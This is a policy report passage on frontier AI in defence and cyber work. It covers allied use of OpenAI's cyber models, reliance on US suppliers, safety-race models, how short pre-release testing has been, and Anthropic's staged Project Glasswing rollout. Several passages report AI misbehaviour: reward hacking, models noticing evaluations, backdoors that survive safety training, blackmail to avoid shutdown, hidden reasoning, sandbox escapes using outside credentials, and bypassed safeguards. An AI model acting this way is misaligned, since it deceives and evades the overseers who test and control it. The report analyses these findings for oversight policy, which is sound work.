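Most of the public evidence comes from Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving advanced cyber models to selected defenders. In November 2026, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, OpenAI published an account of its work with allies. The company chose what to include and had a commercial interest in winning customers.

NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both the text that goes into the models and the text that comes out. "Up to" suggests that this was the busiest month. An AI agent working through a large program may also send the same code to the model many times, and each repeat adds to the count. The figure shows heavy use, but not how many flaws NATO found or fixed. Browne said that NATO would study its token use and costs to compare competing products, so the alliance is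 evidently still working out what it gets for its money.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Four is a small number, but once an institution installs the fixes, attackers can no longer exploit those vulnerabilities there.

OpenAI also cites a joint report by ENISA and CERT-EU on a review of 27 software projects. The reviewers used several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The people who maintain the projects assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, about 84. This is encouraging because false alarms waste the time of maintainers, who are often volunteers. The result is also more credible than a company's own count, since outsiders judged whether the flaws were real.

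But the percentage covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. If the models flagged 1,000 possible flaws and human reviewers discarded 900 before contacting anyone, the maintainers could still confirm 95% of those they examined, even though most of the models' suggestions were wrong. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the number of issues originally flagged or the number of serious flaws the models missed. It also combines results from different companies' models, so the 95% is not a score for OpenAI's models specifically.

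The best example comes from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, which used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik routers. The team tested the flaws on real equipment and reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. The fixes could also benefit anyone else with the same routers.

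The French and German cyber agencies also have access to the models, but the account includes no results from them. In Ukraine, the Ministry of Digital Transformation is using Daybreak to look for flaws in civilian infrastructure. OpenAI describes the aims of that work but does not say how many flaws it has found. A NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre organised the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, where participants built AI agents and worked alongside them. Because this was training, it provides little evidence of how the agents would perform against a real enemy.

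Larger claims from other vendors need more caution. Anthropic estimated that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects, while IBM has cited 3,900 for one of Anthropic's models. OpenUK warns that such figures are largely self-reported and not directly comparable.

These results, like the Pentagon's figures for its own AI tools, do not show how much the newest model added. Fixing flaws may also become the bottleneck before finding them does. ENISA worries that reports will overload open-source maintainers and that more frequent patches will interrupt services. An ally that cannot keep up with today's patches would gain little from a longer list of flaws.

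### Dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off

A country that relies on American models depends on the American government to keep allowing access. According to Lawfare, export controls shut off Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, and access did not return for 18 days. A July 2026 action plan published by the Council of the EU acknowledges that frontier cyber capabilities are mainly developed outside the Union.

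The market argument makes this worry worse. Its supporters value American technology abroad partly because customers will find it hard to leave. A foreign minister who reads the same documents can conclude that her country should avoid getting locked in.

Supporters can reply that dependence on China would be worse, and that a buyer can limit the damage by using several suppliers. But three American suppliers would give NATO little protection from a decision in Washington that covers all three. A better safeguard would be a second model outside American control, kept ready for urgent work even if it is weaker. The exports programme's exception for a friendly country's own companies could help, though only where such a company has a good enough model.

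In cyber defence, a cut-off would do the most harm during an attack. An ally that uses a model to search old software for flaws can wait 18 days, but one that has built the model into its round-the-clock monitoring may not be able to. Such an ally should know how to run its monitoring without the model before it signs the contract.

### Leakage through partners

Wide supply also gives an adversary more places to get the technology. A buyer might resell chips or rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. A thief might copy a model's weights from an ally's network, and a hacker might use a stolen login to query the model.

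The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules in the same week that it named the 33 consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

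Supporters of exports reply that rules like these allow exports to continue safely. The America First Policy Institute, which favours exports, wants "rigorous and consistent security rules" to prevent diversion. That may work for chips, since officials can count them and inspect a data centre. Copied model weights are harder to recover, because a thief can keep a copy without the owner noticing anything missing.

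The seriousness of the risk depends on why the country is getting the technology. A national cyber agency can use a model on the developer's servers, with a few dozen vetted users and monitored traffic, without the weights leaving the developer. Following the market argument would mean supplying many more customers and, in Qatar's case, placing hundreds of thousands of chips on foreign soil. Evidence that a small group of Polish researchers used a model well is therefore poor evidence that selling whole packages to dozens of countries is safe.

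### Cheaper Chinese models

According to Lawfare, Chinese developers trail American ones by only a few months. Some publish their weights, which a foreign government can download, run on its own computers and keep even if relations with Beijing break down. For translation or routine office work, that government may not care that an American model is slightly better. The weights may be free, but the government still has to pay for computers and staff.

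An ally could combine American and Chinese technology rather than choose an entire system from one country. It could, for example, buy American chips, install them in an American-built data centre and run a Chinese model on them. The United States would sell the hardware but would not gain the influence over standards that supporters of the coalition argument expect. The exports programme bars Chinese open-weight models from approved packages, but that rule covers only what the consortium sells, and a customer could still install one later.

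Supporters of wide supply see Chinese competition as a reason to sell harder. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration wants to help American firms win foreign customers from Chinese rivals such as Huawei, which has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, so its growth abroad does not by itself show that governments there are choosing Chinese AI models.

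An American package can compete by offering better models, financing and people to install the system. American companies could also publish more open-weight models. This would address allies' fear of being cut off, because Washington could not switch off a copy on an ally's computers. But the developer also could not withdraw that copy if testers later found that it helped with dangerous tasks.

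## The case that pressure to deploy cuts safety testing

Tests before delivery matter more when a developer cannot take back a model it has delivered. Critics of fast deployment argue that fixed deadlines leave less time for these tests because they come at the end of a project. They rarely claim that officials tell companies to skip a test.

### How a deadline shortens a test

Someone other than the testers usually sets the deadline. A rival may announce a model for June, or a buyer may want new models within 30 days of public release, as Hegseth does in his January 2026 strategy. If training runs two weeks late and the deadline stays the same, testers have two weeks less to test the trained model.

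Testers can start before training ends, but only on a checkpoint, an intermediate version that the developer is still changing. Later training may add an ability or weaken a safeguard after the tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators use extra time to design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that do not work and run them again. With only a few days, evaluators have to rely mostly on tests they already have and are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that long evaluations take up the developer's staff time and could interfere with its release schedule.

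Findings can also come too late to act on. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, according to a timeline in the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Six days may be enough to tighten a filter, but retraining and retesting a model would normally take much longer. If METR had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or release the model with a quick patch.

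By then the customer has made plans too. A military unit may have booked training sessions and stopped paying for its old software. The drawbacks of postponing are obvious, while the harm from an undetected fault is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. A manager can therefore approve the release without deciding that safety matters less than speed.

A deadline does less damage if the developer tests throughout training, or if the buyer will accept last year's model for another month.

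### Why military use raises the stakes

Outside researchers cannot query a model on a secret network, and the cleared staff who use it generally cannot publish what goes wrong. Those staff may still benefit when outsiders find faults in the public version of the same model. But if the developer has altered the model for government use, outsiders cannot examine the changes, and a fault that testers missed could last for years.

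The faults may also be ones that ordinary reliability tests miss. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on national-security uses of AI, concerns misalignment, where a system pursues an objective its makers did not intend. A misaligned targeting system may have learned to look for the wrong targets, and a more capable version would find more of them. The system can still pass its tests, because the wrong objective and the right one may produce the same behaviour until conditions change.

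CNAS describes two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and rate its attempts. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a goal other than the intended one. A game-playing agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end.

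Language models are also harder to test because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more often. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training.

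Short tests are poorly suited to finding such faults. A tester with three days can run a standard set of questions, but the model may recognise them, and building a convincing imitation of an intelligence agency's network takes far longer. But more testing is not always better. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check this reasoning for signs of deception. CNAS warns that if agencies punish developers for what they find there, the developers may train their models to hide it.

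Developers have also designed much of their alignment work to make models helpful, honest and harmless for ordinary users. Military and intelligence work sometimes requires the opposite, such as withholding information from a user without the right clearance, helping to deceive an enemy or supporting an authorised use of force. A consumer test might count a refusal to discuss explosives as a success, but an officer planning a strike needs an answer. The test is also a poor measure of whether the model can tell an ambulance from a military truck when an enemy is trying to confuse it.

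These dangers are partly speculative. In one experiment, leading models often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS accepts the criticism that such scenarios are unrealistic, and it notes that models have behaved worse in experiments than in actual use. Few researchers have studied whether a military setting makes misalignment more likely. CNAS also calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate, and it argues for better testing without asking agencies to wait.

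CNAS notes that the Pentagon's AI office defines alignment in its lexicon as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. That makes it somewhat more likely that Hegseth was accepting a risk from the models themselves when he referred to "imperfect alignment", though he does not cite the definition.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the argument a mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

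The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team whose own AI succeeds
- 1 − e for a team when a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both start with a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But in the roughly half of cases it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected value by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

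Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. A further cut of 0.01 would bring each team a gain of 0.005 and an equal loss, so they stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. If both had kept complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the example, both teams choose complete safety. If there are five teams instead of two, with enmity still at 1, each chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If μ doubles to 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, two teams with enmity at 1 also choose complete safety.

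How a government buys can affect these numbers. A single huge contract for whoever finishes first makes losing worse, which in effect raises e. Splitting the work among several suppliers lowers e, but it may also keep more teams in the race.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that each team chooses only once, and that no customer or regulator can reject an unsafe system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. In addition, s is a safety level, not a number of testing days. A company that halves its testing time has not necessarily halved s, because the second half of the tests might have found nothing.

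Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually adjust their speed while watching each other, rather than choosing once. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

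Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety research. Restraint is then better for both if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year. But they may still race if each expects the other to.

The two models differ on the effect of information about capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' worked example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if all teams know everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their firms can respond to what they see, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams make one irreversible choice after learning how close the race is. Companies that release several models a year look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

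Other theorists doubt that danger makes racers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that higher risk does not deter a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. The paper is about rival nations, and its result depends on second place being almost worthless. It applies less well to AI companies, because the Pentagon buys from several of them and a supplier that comes second this spring can sell its next model in the autumn.

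Mandatory audits would not necessarily remove the pressure to deploy. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the accord will not slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still make development at a given speed safer. The main figures for speed and risk in Gan's model come from a scenario, so the model illustrates the incentive but does not measure it.

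### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers of the newer o3 had days. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released versions and that automation had made testing faster.

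The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline in outside testers' access. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, but it seems to have had no special access for some time after that, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The few days of access given for some later models were therefore an improvement on that period.

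Miclchen used an AI model to collect the published testing times and spot-checked the results, so small errors are possible. Other sources support two of the entries. Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted between two and three weeks.

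| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
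| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing periods in the table are short, but they did not get steadily shorter. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came out after the Financial Times report. The testers were also doing different jobs, and a biology laboratory's question set may take less time than a search for hidden deception. Still, all of these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks.

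Claude Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that lack of time can limit what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, first received a version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only 73 days before Opus 4.6. A 20-business-day test takes about four weeks, so one that began after training would have taken up more than a third of that gap.

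### Rivals or government buyers?

In the o3 case, the reported cause was commercial. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says that one person testing o3 told the Financial Times that the company wanted to release the model faster because demand had grown.

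The timing also makes government demand less likely to be the main cause. METR had a week or less to test o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all came out before the Pentagon awarded its June and July 2025 contracts. Hegseth's 30-day criterion came later still. It could have added to the pressure on the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but the public accounts of those tests do not mention a government buyer.

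The government has more clearly reduced its own capacity to test. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to shrink by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said this would remove redundant work. The cut leaves fewer people to check whether AI-guided weapons work outside demonstrations. It is not evidence that defence contracts shorten companies' own tests, because the office did not test commercial models for their developers.

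The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, similarly objects that Trump's Memorandum 11 replaced Biden's memorandum without offering a risk-management framework like the one that came with Biden's. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the new text for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too.

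EPIC wrote its criticism four days after Trump signed the memorandum, when the replacement policy was not due for another three months, so the gap may have been temporary. The criticism also concerns how agencies use AI, and even the old framework did not give METR or Apollo more time to test unreleased models.

Congress, meanwhile, has asked for more testing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 tells the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. If agencies enforce those standards, the government's buying power could lengthen some tests.

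### When competition rewards reliability

Supporters of fast adoption reply that an agency that receives a faulty model may buy the next one elsewhere, so a company that skips tests to win business sooner risks losing it. CNAS extends the point to countries and expects the advantage to go to those that can field reliable systems.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safer team attracts no extra customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models something closer to an ordinary market. Teams that ignore safety move faster, but they risk a setback in which they alone lose everything they have gained. A larger loss weakens the case for ignoring safety.

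There is some evidence that companies respond to such incentives. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were particularly prone to reward hacking, which in programming can mean passing an automated check without writing correct code. Both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. Programmers can see when code does not work and switch suppliers, so the companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem, whatever their other motives.

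The incentive to test is much weaker for faults that buyers cannot see. CNAS notes that outsiders find it hard to judge whether a developer has done enough alignment work, while anyone can compare benchmark scores. A company that spends another month looking for hidden deception and finds none has little to show buyers, and a rival may publish a better score in the meantime. Some harms fall on people other than the buyer, so an agency has little commercial reason to pay for tests of whether the model it buys could help a stranger make a weapon.

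CNAS wants the government to be able to evaluate models without relying only on developers' claims. An agency that cannot do this may compare a supplier that tested its model for three months with one that tested for three days and see only that the second can deliver sooner.

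## The case that review and speed can go together

An agency that cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one may buy whichever arrives first, or it may buy neither. An official who has only the supplier's word that a model is safe has good reason to delay authorising it. A test report she trusts would let her approve it sooner, perhaps with limits on what the model may do. On this view, review can speed up deployment if testers start early and other offices accept their results.

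### "Assured intelligence"

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says that Trump's Memorandum 11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In the pair of essays by him and Horowitz, he calls this an "assured intelligence model." He argues that the government depends on models it did not build and cannot copy, so it has to use its position as a large customer. It offers contracts and research partnerships, backs its demands with penalties, and builds its own means of checking what it buys. He says agencies should test a system before deployment, monitor it in use, and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong.

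The memorandum's timetable fits this reading badly, because the order to deploy took effect four months before the standard test methods were due. Nguyen himself writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He wants Congress to put the assurance rules into law and fund the evaluators.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likes much of the text, which makes commanders responsible for how they use AI, as experts from both parties have long wanted. But he doubts that the administration will carry it out. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that this White House has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits. Better wording would not settle that doubt, but an agency could help address it by publicly rejecting a model that failed its tests.

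### Staged release

Staged release is the main practical way to combine speed and review, because it lets some people use a model while others are still testing it. If a model needs 60 days of testing before it is safe to release to the public, the developer could give it to 50 security teams on day 10. Those teams would get a 50-day head start, and the testers would still have all 60 days. The trusted-partner scheme in Executive Order 14409 is based on the same idea.

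The best-documented case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group instead of the public. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners, and added over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed $100 million in usage credits, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing*.

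Anthropic controlled access mainly by choosing the users. It did not believe that any company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop strangers from misusing such a model. The partners also needed the model to do things a public version would have to refuse, such as building a working attack to prove a flaw was real.

They mostly used the model to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic itself scanned open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws the model had rated serious in those projects. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. At that rate, the full list would contain just under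 3,900 serious flaws, which is probably the source of the lower figure IBM has cited.

The partners also learned that fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By October the partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws of all severities and released just over 9,300 patches, or about 7%, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. A public release in April would have given hackers the same tool while maintainers were this far behind.

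#### From partners to the public

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers, once each had met its security requirements. It also said that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later it launched two models of the same class and said it now had safeguards against misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). The company may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote the first post, but outsiders had little time to examine them before the launch.

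Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had been a Glasswing partner since April, but its work with Mythos Preview could hardly have tested safeguards that Anthropic had not finished. Anthropic learned a lot from the two months of limited use about the model's abilities and about patching, but much less about whether the public version's safeguards would stop a determined outsider. Officials then used staged release themselves. Later that month, they allowed the limited release of Mythos 5 but kept the public model, Fable 5, restricted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*.

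Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme in October and sorted users into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems.

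Anthropic tested how much difference the tiers make by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Red Team Access therefore gives users most of what a hacker would want, and its safety depends on vetting and monitoring.

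### What staged release cannot do

Vetting users does not rule out theft, leaks or mistakes. Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. If each gave 20 people access, a thief would have about 4,000 accounts to try. A single dishonest employee could also pass a working attack to somebody else. Anthropic requires participants in the October programme, with an exception for some organisations, to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but it may find the misuse only after it has happened. An honest security tester with permission to attack one company's network could also enter another company's address by mistake.

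A small group will also miss rare faults. If one user in 10,000 would come across a particular fault, a group of 4,000 has about a one-in-three chance of finding it, while a million public users would run into it about 100 times. Glasswing's partners also did similar work to one another. Bank security teams looking for holes in their own software are unlikely to discover that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus.

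Choosing some defenders leaves out others. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State complains that limited access excludes most cybersecurity practitioners while attackers use whatever they can get. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. In June it also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and one of them could release its model to everyone without strong safeguards.

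### Who should test, and who should decide

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that developers set most of the rules for access themselves, case by case. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, would each give government-backed testers a larger role. Anthropic's tiers, which are already in use, are the nearest industry equivalent.

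| | Who tests | Who decides | Powers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | A new agency built on CAISI, with accredited outside evaluators | The agency, subject to the courts | Orders ranging from a patch to a temporary restriction | 30 days before release, 72 hours in an emergency |
| Liu | Existing federally funded research centres | Cleared federal agencies | Those of the present voluntary order | Adds some time to a process of up to 30 days |
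| Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside testers | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Blocking requests and refusing access | A few days to a few weeks to vet an applicant |

#### A review agency with legal powers

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an agency that can match the remedy to the fault. If users found a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the agency might require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to wrongdoers, the agency could require narrower access and better logging. It could temporarily restrict a model that had a dangerous ability and safeguards that users could bypass. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, and the government would have to prove its case in writing within 30 days.

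Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for an emergency review because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results from its earlier 30-day review. This is plausible for a reported trick that testers can try themselves, but it would not work for a model the agency had never seen.

Rasser would also have restrictions lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. That protects developers from endless delay, but restrictions could end before an overworked agency finishes its work. If its staff need 35 days to confirm a serious fault, the restriction ends on day 30 with the fault still there. This is a real risk because CAISI has only about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

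He expects the agency to help exports too. Allies would first accept one another's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and much later align their export controls. Companies would then not have to repeat the same test in every country. The United States and the EU have already committed to seek mutual recognition in cybersecurity, a related field, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says a grand transatlantic agreement on AI "appears unfeasible now".

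#### Research centres as assessors

Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Her plan, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), would add federally funded research and development centres as assessors. MITRE (2025), which runs several of these centres, explains that the government funds but does not control them, and that they do not compete with industry. Liu's candidates include one of MITRE's centres and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. She accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money.

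These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, so they would be well placed to resist a developer's pressure for a quick pass. They would be less well placed to resist the same pressure from the Pentagon. They depend on government sponsors, and the Pentagon, which would pick the assessors under Liu's plan, is in a hurry to get the models.

Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A water company could then see whether it qualified, or challenge a refusal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to a precedent in export rules, which have for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. This may reassure officials who worry that publishing criteria would expose secrets.

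Anthropic's scheme can move faster than either plan because it doesn't need a new law or a new assessor. But Anthropic sells the access it vets people for, and it can change the tiers at any time.

### A precedent from government computing

Rasser and Liu both compare their plans with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. A cloud service goes through one standard security assessment, which any agency can then rely on. Rasser says this helped agencies adopt cloud computing faster, but he gives no figures for the time saved.

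The later record is mixed. MITRE (2024) urged FedRAMP to deal with rising costs and cut redundant assessments, which reusable approvals should prevent. It also recommended measuring whether reviews improve security, not just their cost and speed. By 2026 a backlog had built up. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* (2026), the programme proposed to reduce it by letting well-prepared companies apply that year without an agency sponsor, as long as they still completed a full assessment.

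FedRAMP also has a faster track for conversational AI services, which offers a basic authorisation in 60 days. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, a vendor's guide, explains that applicants must meet all six requirements and that most cannot. Those who qualify go to the front of the queue but face the same security checks. Unless FedRAMP also adds reviewers, everyone else waits longer. FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services, so its timelines are a poor guide to how long it takes to find a dangerous ability in a model.

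### When review and speed compete

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that a 30-day government review would not delay releases, because developers could go through it while making their other preparations. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days. Sacks's argument holds only if testers are available when the model arrives.

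Reviews may not keep pace with releases. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. If each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI released a model every 49 days, and each review occupied one team for 30 days, the reviews would take 150 team-days in every 49 days, and one team could do about a third of them. Sacks wants the order to cover only models that are a real step up in cyber ability. If one release in four qualified, a single team could just about keep up, though an emergency review would put it behind again.

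More testers would make it easier to review models quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry. Until such a centre has hired its staff, officials have to delay some models, test some less thoroughly or leave some untested.

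More staff cannot help much with a flaw that nobody knows how to fix quickly. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. By November the figure for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That improvement took five months and two new versions. A 30-day review of Mythos 5 might have found the problem in time, but Anthropic would probably still have had to choose between holding the model back for months and releasing it with limits.

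The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 and its public version suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Three outside groups, including UK AISI and METR, tested the underlying model before release. Another month would have given them more results, but it might not have given them a way to stop the model from noticing the test.

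Review and speed conflict most directly when an operational need is urgent. Imagine that hackers are inside a military hospital's network on the day a developer finishes a model that could find them. Rasser's 72-hour review would not help, because it is meant to restrict a model quickly, and the hospital wants one released quickly. The agency should first try the best model it has already tested. If that fails, an official could allow one team to use the new model for a week on a copy of the network, much as the Pentagon's counter-drone rules allow interim approval. The testers would lose no time, but the hospital would take the risk before it had their results.

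## How long government review takes and what it finds

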